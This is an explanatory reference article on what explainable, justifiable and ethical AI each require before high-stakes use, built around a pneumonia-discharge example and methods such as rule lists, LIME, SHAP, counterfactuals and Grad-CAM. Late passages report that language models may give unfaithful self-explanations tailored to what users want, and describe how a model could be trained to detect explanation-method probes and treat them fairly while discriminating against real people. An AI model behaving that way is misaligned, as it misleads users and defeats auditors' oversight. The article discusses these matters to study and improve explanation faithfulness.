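# Explainable, justifiable and ethical AI: what each requires before high-stakes deployment

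## The three programmes and what maturity means

Explainable AI, justifiable AI and ethical AI are three research programmes about what people should be able to show before they let a machine take part in decisions that can seriously harm someone. Researchers in explainable AI want to know how a system reached its output, those in justifiable AI whether good reasons support the decision, and those in ethical AI whether the system's conduct, and people's use of it, is morally acceptable. These aims are often compatible, but some defenders of justifiable AI think that the usual methods of explaining a system cannot do what they are meant to do, and on a rival view, a good enough record of correct outputs makes both explanations and justifications unnecessary.

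Suppose a woman of 61 comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. The hospital uses a model trained on past patients' records to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. It puts her risk at 2 per cent, below the hospital's cut-off of 4 per cent, and the screen shows advice to treat her at home. She has asthma, lives alone and would rather stay. The doctor on duty has eleven other patients waiting.

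The doctor may want to know which inputs produced the advice. Normal blood pressure may have lowered the estimate, or something odd may have. But even a complete explanation of how the model worked could leave open whether the woman should go home. To decide that, the doctor needs medical and personal reasons: how likely she is to get worse overnight, whether anyone would notice if she did, what she might catch on a ward, and what she wants. Some of these may be missing from the model's data.

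It also matters whether the hospital should be allowed to use the tool this way at all, and which patients its errors harm. If the model underestimates risk mainly for people who seldom see a doctor and so have sparse records, those patients could bear nearly all the harm even when the overall error rate is very low. And if the hospital bought the tool to free beds, someone should ask who agreed to accept these errors in exchange.

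*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real precedent for this case. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. On another dataset the gap was only about 0.02. A third method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the pattern to send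 them home would have deprived them of the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have repaired the asthma error in the networks, but they worried that nobody could tell what other errors of that kind the networks contained.

In the invented patient's case, "her asthma lowered the estimate" might correctly explain how the model reached its advice, but it would be a terrible reason to follow that advice.

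### The terms

In this reference, an *explanation* is an account of how a system arrived at an output. A *justification* gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system, is right or acceptable. The hospital might therefore owe two justifications, one for sending this woman home and one for using the model on pneumonia patients in general. It could have a good justification for using the model but none for discharging her.

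A *black box* is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. It may be too large or too tangled, or its owner may keep it secret. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that it also depends on who is looking, since a model can be clear to its developers and opaque to doctors. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to follow its working directly. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight, which an expert could set to zero or change from negative to positive. A *post hoc explanation* of a black box comes from a separate method applied after the output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. If the hospital's screen attributes the output to the woman's blood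 pressure when her asthma influenced it most, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it looks.

Two further terms come from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is the reason that moved an agent to act, whether or not it was a good one. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whatever caused the action. If the doctor sends the woman home because the shift is nearly over, that is the motivating reason. She may also recover just as well at home, with less risk of infection. Those would be normative reasons for sending her home, even if the doctor never considered them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their case for justifiable AI on this distinction.

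*Reliability* is how often a system's outputs are correct under the conditions in which people use it. Developers usually estimate it by testing a model on records held back during training, but Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the estimate holds only if there are enough of these records and they resemble the cases met in practice. *Over-reliance* is following a system's advice when it is wrong, which is a danger for a doctor with eleven people waiting. The *decision subject* is the person a decision is about. In the hospital, the patient is the decision subject and the doctor is the system's user, and what helps one may not help the other.

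"Ethical AI" has two senses. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, separates the ethics of AI systems as tools that people make and use from machine ethics, which is ethics for the systems themselves. In the machine-ethics sense, an ethical discharge model would itself take moral considerations into account. For instance, it might not advise a patient to go home if she has nobody to look in on her. In the tool sense, the duties fall on people. The developers must check whether errors cluster in one group, and the hospital must decide whether the use is fair and tell patients about it. A hospital could meet all these duties with a model that does no moral reasoning, and a model that weighed moral considerations well could still serve a purpose that nobody should have approved.

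### Where the programmes came from

For about fifty years, people have wanted computers to explain their advice. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, traces this wish to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Its makers doubted that doctors would follow advice they could not check, so they designed it to answer questions about its recommendations. This was fairly easy because people had written all of its rules. It is harder with machine learning, because the models derive their own rules from data.

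DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a funded programme to address the problem. Its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), planned a four-year effort, starting in May 2017, to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust includes knowing when not to trust a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report by the programme's manager, lists "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" among the questions a user should be able to ask a system. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme brought post hoc methods into the mainstream and treated interpretable models as something of an afterthought. If so, it departed from its call, which named interpretable models as one of three strategies worth funding.

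The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year. It gives people some rights over automated decisions about them, including a right to contest such decisions, though how much explanation it requires is disputed. DARPA's call describes an end user who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations, whereas the European right belongs, as Hadfield stresses, to the person the decision affects. The word "explanation" therefore entered public debate with two audiences, roughly the doctor and the patient in the invented case, and this has caused a lot of confusion since.

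In the late 2010s, governments, companies and research institutes wrote ethics guidelines for AI. The Beijing AI Principles and the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group both date from 2019. Nearly all of these guidelines call for transparency, which may be one reason people still treat explainable systems as automatically ethical.

"Justifiable AI" is the newest of the three labels. In *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, Wehnert (2023) says she coined the term for systems that show users evidence for and against an output, but acknowledges that Hadfield had already used the phrase in a different sense. In August 2026, Górski (2026) still described it as a novel term that is scarce in the literature, in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*.

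Justifiable AI does not yet have one meaning. In Wehnert's version, the hospital's software would fetch medical sources for and against sending the woman home and leave the doctor to judge. Hadfield would judge the decision by a community's rules and norms, which here means checking whether whoever made it considered the available facts carefully, with the patient's interests in mind, and without discounting her pain because of her race. Babic and colleagues propose that a system is justifiable when there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms, so they would look at all the pneumonia patients, not just this one. Gillis and Simons, writing about the GDPR, seem right to argue that one has to settle who is justifying what to whom before deciding what sort of explanation to demand.

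The older terms are also used inconsistently. Afroogh and colleagues complain that some authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably while others distinguish between them. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) reviewed the literature in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* and found "justification" used as a synonym for explanation, as one part of an explanation, and as something separate. They illustrate the separate use with software for reading chest X-rays, where an explanation describes how the system processed the image and a justification draws on outside information, such as the patient's history or how common a diagnosis is. Górski wants the legal term "explanation" to cover justification as well. A hospital's claim that it can explain its decisions is therefore unclear unless the hospital defines "explain".

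### A yardstick of maturity

*Maturity* here means that a given use of AI has a stated target, a test the system can fail, evidence from real use, and someone answerable who must act on failure. This definition is the reference's own and applies to uses, not technologies, so the same model could be mature for adults in one hospital and immature for children in another. It is neutral between the programmes, since supporters of explanations and supporters of plain reliability can each set their own target. It does favour things that can be checked, and some of what matters is hard to check. Babic and colleagues suggest, for example, that giving a patient reasons may be a way of respecting her even when the reasons change nothing. An assessor can check whether she received reasons she understood, but can hardly check whether she felt respected.

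**A stated target.** Before using the model, the hospital writes down what it should achieve. It might require that patients sent home on the model's advice die or return within thirty days no more often than patients did when doctors decided without the model. If the hospital also uses explanations, they need their own target, perhaps that doctors catch more of the model's mistakes with them than without. Choosing the target is difficult. The pneumonia models predicted patients' risk of death under whatever care they received, but a doctor deciding on a discharge needs the risk *if the patient goes home*. Huang and Grote give another example, in which health costs were used as a poor substitute for health needs.

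A test is useful only if a flawed system can fail it. If the hospital set aside a third of its old records and checked the model's predictions against them, it would miss the asthma error. Asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often, so a model that had learned the pattern would score better. To catch the error, a test would have to examine asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care, or let lung specialists inspect the model's rules, which is possible only if the model is interpretable. For explanations and justifications, a demonstration in which software prints a plausible reason beside each piece of advice tests nothing if the software would also print one beside bad advice. A better trial would mix wrong advice with right and count how often doctors refuse the wrong advice.

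**Evidence from real use.** Huang and Grote observe that many machine learning models do very well in training and then fail in the world, because the population has changed or because the model learned a misleading pattern. The hospital therefore has to follow the patients who go home. It also has to watch the doctors, because a model that is right 95 times in 100 does harm in the other five if tired staff have stopped checking. Good evidence is hard to get. The hospital can't observe how a patient who stays on the ward would have fared at home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise care just to collect cleaner data.

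**Someone answerable must act on failure.** The hospital names a person, say its medical director, who receives the figures every month and has to suspend the tool if patients fare worse than the target allows. A committee that may note the figures without acting would not be enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats who approved a judgment and who supervises it as a separate kind of information, which neither an account of the inputs nor a defence of the standards supplies. Medicine already has many of the procedures and institutions needed. Hadfield lists review by colleagues, hospital procedures for when things go wrong, licensing bodies and malpractice suits. The hospital has to add a way to bring the model's errors to their attention. The woman with pneumonia can object to her own discharge, but she cannot be relied on to find the model's fault,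 because judging its reliability takes statistical training and access to many other patients' results. Huang and Grote therefore place the burden of showing reliability on the developers and on the institution that uses the model.

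## Explainable AI: its aims and methods

A medical director who may have to suspend a faulty model needs a way to find the fault, which good test scores can hide. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94 per cent of its test posts right, but the words behind its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup test (89 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69 per cent), so choosing by newsgroup score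 would have meant picking the worse classifier.

Supporters of explainable AI build much of their case on examples like this. A test score measures how often a system was right on one set of cases. If people can also see what the system relied on, they can sometimes tell that it was right for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

### Aims and audiences

Developers can use explanations to find bias as well as other faults. For *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. It did well on images from the search engine that supplied its training data, but its accuracy on other test images was only 82 per cent. Heat maps of its predictions showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and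 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images in each class the same, and the retrained network reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

A person affected by a model's decision usually can't retrain the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose three aims for explanations to such a person: to help her understand why she got the decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change to get a different one in future. They argue that none of these requires her to understand the model's internal logic.

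Explanations might also teach people something about the world. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this to become the main use once AI was much better than people at a task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chess, where researchers found new concepts inside a model that human players could adopt. A pneumonia model might likewise have learned a warning sign that doctors overlook. But it might also have learned, wrongly, that asthma protects people from pneumonia, so doctors would have to test whatever they learned from it.

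The audience for an explanation also affects how much of the model it should cover and when it should arrive. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish *global* explanations, which describe a whole model, from *local* ones, which describe a single prediction. On their account, a regulator needs a global explanation before approving a system. A doctor needs a local one immediately, to decide whether to act on the system's advice, and a patient needs a local one to challenge that advice. An accident investigator needs both kinds after an accident.

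McDermid and colleagues illustrate why a regulator needs explanations with two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Both were right about 87 per cent of the time, so a regulator with only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT, a method for scoring how much each input matters to a network, showed large differences between them. One network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, and relied on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues add that ignoring gender or ethnicity seldom makes a model free of bias, so a regulator can use the scores to decide what to ask about but not to determine which network is fair.

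### Interpretable models and Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would compute the same thing and could replace it, so an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten, a doctor using both doesn't know whether her current case is one of the exceptions, and she has to worry about errors in two models instead of one.

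Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
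- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check this by hand and dispute it. A judge can see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the present charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. The form also has less to get wrong. If a form has 130 entries, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, more than half of all completed forms would contain at least one.

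The example is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably follow its formula if its owner published it. The three rules therefore show that the courts didn't need a *secret* model. To argue that they don't need a complicated one either, Rudin relies on other comparisons, in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones.

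A computer found the three rules by searching for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases the list gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is added only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible lists, but the algorithm, CORELS, uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Similar methods produce scoring systems, which add a point for some factors and subtract a point for others. Doctors have used handmade scoring systems for decades.

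The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more complex model that learns a separate contribution for each feature, and often for some pairs of features, and adds them up. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses, this makes the local explanation exact. If the sum for a patient includes a large negative amount for asthma, that amount is what asthma contributed to the prediction.

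### How much accuracy do interpretable models cost?

Rudin thinks the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is largely a myth for structured data, meaning data in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Many researchers assume the trade-off exists, and DARPA's call for proposals included a chart of it, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the various algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again.

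Recent comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, using the same 0.5-to-1 measure as the pneumonia project. The EBM averaged 0.919. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine too many small decision trees for anyone to follow, each averaged 0.917. However, sixteen of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM did especially well on those. Calculations from the published averages put the EBM at about 0.908 and LightGBM at about 0.909 on the 24 real datasets, a difference that would hardly ever matter in a hospital. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also ranks the EBM above XGBoost, on datasets where the task was to predict a quantity.

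*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those designed to use the fewest rules or terms took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, but argues that the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision outweighs both.

Rudin's position is much harder to defend for images, text and very large models. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist could not make sense of its individual contribution. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that models that add up separate contributions also lose accuracy when the answer depends on many features acting together. Babic and colleagues think that some complex models may have no equally good simple alternative, and that this concern is most pressing for the large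 general-purpose models now in wide use. For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network, for instance by having it compare a new image with earlier cases. In 2018 she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was mainly with health records, criminal justice, energy and finance, where data often comes in tables.

A simple type of model can also be unreadable in practice. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a decision tree learning whether one number is larger than another. The tree can only compare each number with fixed cut-offs, so it needs many if-then rules to express this simple comparison, and those rules are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

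Rudin suggests that governments consider banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, because compliance would take a vendor a few weeks at most, and a hospital buying the model would learn how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

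### Scoring the inputs of a black box

Suppose the hospital has a black box anyway. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction at a time, and it needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the features switched off. (For text it deletes words, and for images it greys out patches.) It runs the black box on every copy and notes the output. Then it fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the copies closest to the real record most heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

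$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *x* is the patient's record, *f* is the black box and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. The term π measures how close each copy is to *x*. The first part, 𝓛, is the local misfit: the squared differences between *f* and *g* over all the copies, weighted by closeness. The second part, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a limit on the number of features, such as ten.

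Babic and colleagues compare the simple local model to a straight line touching a curve, which may fit well at one point but can't follow the curve everywhere. The weights for one patient may therefore be wrong for the next. If the black box's predictions curve sharply even among very similar patients, no straight line will fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the line fits along with the explanation.

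SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also gives each feature a number, but it chooses the numbers by a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. The share of feature *i* is

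$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that excludes *i*. Lundberg and Lee use *f*(*S*) to mean the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in the expected prediction from learning feature *i* when *S* is already known. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula averages the change from learning *i* over every possible order of revealing the features.

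The calculation is easy to do by hand with two features. Another of the hospital's pneumonia patients is an elderly man with a low oxygen level. Without either feature, the model predicts a 10 per cent risk of death. The prediction rises to 18 per cent with his age alone, 25 per cent with his oxygen level alone, and 40 per cent with both.

| Order in which the features are revealed | Points from age | Points from oxygen level |
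|---|---|---|
| Age, then oxygen level | 18 − 10 = 8 | 40 − 18 = 22 |
| Oxygen level, then age | 40 − 25 = 15 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| Average | 11.5 | 18.5 |

The two averages add up to 30 points, the full rise from 10 to 40 per cent. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide up a prediction that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP over LIME, whose usual settings can break the first or third condition.

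The calculation behind "age 11.5, oxygen 18.5" doesn't support the conclusion that getting the man's oxygen level back to normal would lower his risk by 18.5 points, though he might read it that way. Hiding his oxygen level lowers the estimate by 22 points, from 40 to 18, and even the 18 is an expectation for people of his age with all sorts of oxygen levels, not a forecast for him after treatment. The two numbers also don't show that age and low oxygen are worse together. Separately they add 8 and 15 points, and the combination adds another 7, which SHAP splits evenly between them.

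He also can't tell from the shares whether 40 per cent is a good estimate, or whether low oxygen itself endangers him or is only a sign of something else that does. The shares also give him no reason for or against a bed in intensive care. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods in general describe how a prediction came about, and that the people who built and use the system have to supply the reasons that would justify acting on the prediction.

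SHAP takes more computation as the number of features grows. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so in practice the software estimates the shares from a sample of groups. It also often treats the features as independent of one another, though age and oxygen level are unlikely to be independent.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, a bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search for an altered record *x′* that solves

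$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is small when the output for the altered record is close to the desired output, *y′*. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the altered record and the real one. The computer raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

The results depend heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a naive measure, they got students with earlier grades of −1.6 or 8.4, and a race of 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were meaningful. They got better results by dividing each feature's change by how much that feature usually varies, adding these up, and restricting race to its two real values. This measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which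 keeps explanations short.

The same experiment exposed a bias. To give the students in the examples an average predicted grade, the counterfactuals changed both exam score and race for black students, but only exam score for white students. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the prediction for that person depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

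Counterfactual explanations suit the woman with asthma from the start of this report. Suppose she learned that, without asthma on her record, the model would have put her risk above the cut-off and recommended admitting her to hospital. She could see that this was odd without knowing any statistics, and she could raise it with the doctor. She would also find out if the asthma entry was a clerical error.

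Counterfactual explanations are much less useful as medical advice. For a network that estimated women's risk of diabetes, one explanation was that a woman's score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. That is true of the network, but she doesn't know how to change her insulin level or whether changing it would make her healthier. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a proper causal model. Rudin objects that the "smallest" change differs from person to person, since one borrower can easily pay off a thousand dollars and another can't. Wachter and colleagues would offer people several counterfactuals to choose from, which helps, though someone still has to decide which ones are realistic.

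### Heat maps

For images, the most familiar explanation is a coloured patch over the part of the picture that mattered. Grad-CAM is a widely used way of making one. The later layers of an image network contain many small grids, called feature maps, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes a class, say "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, and works out how much the score for that class would rise if the activity in each grid rose slightly. It averages this over the grid to get a single weight per grid, and combines the grids:

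$$L^{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c}A^{k}\Bigr)$$

*A* with index *k* is the *k*th grid, and α is its weight for class *c*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence *for* the class. The software then enlarges the result to cover the picture. In some networks the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the patch is blurry.

Rudin criticises heat maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. She prints two maps that an older method made from the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Grad-CAM partly addresses this problem, because Selvaraju and colleagues designed it to produce different maps for different classes. When they showed people a sharpened version of its maps for pictures with two objects, people could tell which object a map was for 61 per cent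 of the time, against 44 per cent with an older method. But the maps still don't show how the network uses the highlighted area. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower left lung can't tell from it whether the network found fluid there or the edge of a hospital label.

### Language models and the inside of networks

If the hospital's software were a language model that read the patient's notes, the doctor could ask it to explain its advice. The reply would be fluent and use medical terms, but it would also be generated text and might not describe how the model arrived at the advice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons for doubt: asking for an explanation may change the answer, the model may write what the user seems to want, and repeating the question can produce a different explanation.

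A language model's explanations of its decisions can still help predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other models predict a language model's behavior with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to improve explanations by inserting a detail into the prompt and rewarding the model for mentioning that detail if, and only if, it changed the decision.

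Other researchers study the network's internal parts directly, an approach they call mechanistic interpretability. In the method that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the researcher proposes that some internal quantity stands for, say, "this patient has asthma", predicts how changing that quantity should affect the output, and then changes it to test the prediction. One difficulty is that a network may represent more features than it has units, so that the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few items from a very long list, where each item ideally stands for one recognisable thing.

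At present, interpretability research is mainly useful to developers. Learning that layers 7 and 9 of a model interact does not help a doctor. Orgad and colleagues, who want the field's findings to be judged by what people can do with them, list some successes. Researchers have removed unwanted behaviour from models by editing specific parts, and Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude during a safety audit. Orgad and colleagues also describe obstacles. Most of the methods need full access to the model, which the owners of leading systems seldom give to outsiders. The methods also take a lot of expertise, and many studies use toy tasks. In one comparison, rewording the prompt or retraining often steered a model better than interpretability methods did.

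### Matching the explanation to the use

With so many methods, a hospital that asks a vendor for "explainability" could get almost anything. It could be more specific by using Sheh and Monteath's classification of explanations by source, depth and scope.

The *source* of an explanation is where its information comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision, for example by reading off the rule that applied. A post hoc explanation draws on information from outside that process, for example by probing the model, as LIME does. Some methods fall in between because they use part of a network's inner workings.

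*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute-level explanation covers how the system used the inputs it was given. Sheh and Monteath distinguish knowing only *which* inputs mattered, which a heat map shows, from knowing *how* they mattered. A model-level explanation also covers how training data and any background knowledge led the system to work that way.

Under *scope*, they distinguish "justification", which explains a particular decision or group of decisions, from "teaching", which helps people understand the system beyond those cases. In this reference's terms, their "justification" is still an explanation, because it gives no reason to think the decision is right.

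Applied to the hospital, the scheme might look like this:

| Who is asking | Source | Depth | Scope | What might serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checking one piece of advice | Introspective | How inputs mattered | One decision | EBM or rule list |
| Patient asking what would have changed it | Post hoc is enough | How inputs mattered | Beyond the decision | Counterfactual |
| Developer looking for suspicious patterns | Post hoc is a start | Which inputs mattered | Many decisions | SHAP or heat maps |
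| Investigator after a death | Introspective | Model level | Both | Interpretable model plus training records |

A post hoc explanation is enough for the patient because anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered record through it. The doctor's row is more debatable. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot does something surprising, a plausible explanation may serve its user better than the true one. That may be fine when a robot has taken a longer route around a building, but a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction makes a doctor more likely to act on that prediction.

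The investigator's row is the most demanding. If an asthmatic patient died at home after the model advised discharge, the investigator might learn from SHAP that asthma lowered the estimate. An interpretable model would show her exactly how much, and that it did so for everyone. Neither would explain why, which was that the asthmatic patients in the training data had gone straight to intensive care. That is a fact about the hospital's past practice and may not be in the data at all. Sheh and Monteath complained in 2018 that researchers largely neglected explanations at this depth. That may no longer be true, but LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and Grad-CAM don't provide them. For investigations and legal compliance, they advise extreme caution with any technique that can't readily supply such explanations, because people then have to verify it partly by statistics on how it behaves.

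## Whether explanations match what the model computed

Most evidence on whether explanations are faithful to the model comes from experiments in which researchers change something and check whether the explanation predicted the result.

### Where a local explanation stops holding

Suppose a model computes *x*². At *x* = 1 the tangent line has a slope of 2, so a local explanation would be that each extra unit of *x* adds about 2 to the output. At *x* = 3 the slope is 6, and someone who extended the tangent line from *x* = 1 would predict an output of 5 instead of 9. The error grows with the square of the distance from *x* = 1. At *x* = −1 the slope is −2, so a small increase in *x* lowers the output.

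Very low and very high body temperatures are both bad signs in pneumonia, so in a sound model a higher temperature might lower one patient's predicted risk and raise another's. LIME could report both effects correctly, but a doctor who took the first as a general rule would misjudge the second patient. Afroogh and colleagues add that simplified explanations tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary. In the hospital, this affects patients close to the 4 per cent cut-off, for whom a doctor most needs an explanation.

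SHAP has a similar weakness. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, SHAP gives age a contribution of −0.22 to the prediction. This is fairly typical, since most patients of about that age get between −0.3 and −0.1. In another of their examples, however, age had a positive contribution for some of the 50 most similar patients and a negative one for others, even among patients of almost the same age.

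Stable shares can also mislead. In a third example, the share for age rose with age across similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed. This can happen because changing age can also change the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

Counterfactual explanations can fail in the same way. A bank tells a 32-year-old woman that she would have got her loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that having more than $14,000 won't hurt and that being 34 won't matter, but with some models either assumption could be false.

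Different methods can also give different results for the same prediction. For the elderly pneumonia patient with low oxygen, a method that added his age to an empty record would report 8 points, one that removed it from the full record would report 15, and SHAP reports the average, 11.5. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A doctor who saw "age: 8" on one screen and "age: 15" on another couldn't tell whether the models differed or only the methods.

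People can exploit these weaknesses. LIME and SHAP run altered records through the model, and many of these records combine values no real patient would have. A dishonest vendor could train a model to recognise such records and treat them fairly while discriminating against real people. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that SHAP and counterfactual explanations can be manipulated. An explanation can also wrongly suggest bias. Afroogh and colleagues mention one that made a criminal justice model seem to depend on race when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

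### Testing for faithfulness

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the inputs it names and see whether the output changes. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology requests. When the researchers deleted the words that the heat maps ranked highest, the model did much worse, so it did depend on those words. But specialists found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive terms and stressed generic ones. The removal test couldn't show whether the model relied on the wrong words or the maps left out other words that mattered as much.

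An explanation that matches what the model computed may still mislead people about the world. Suppose a faulty oxygen sensor adds electrical noise to its readings, and a second sensor records only that noise. A good model would subtract the second reading from the first. Deleting the second reading would make the predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly is faithful, even though the noise has nothing to do with the patient's health.

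*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied a removal test to three commercial language models. The researchers asked each model to answer 100 questions of the kind used in American medical licensing exams and to give its reasoning. Then they blanked out the elements that the reasoning cited, one at a time, and asked again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

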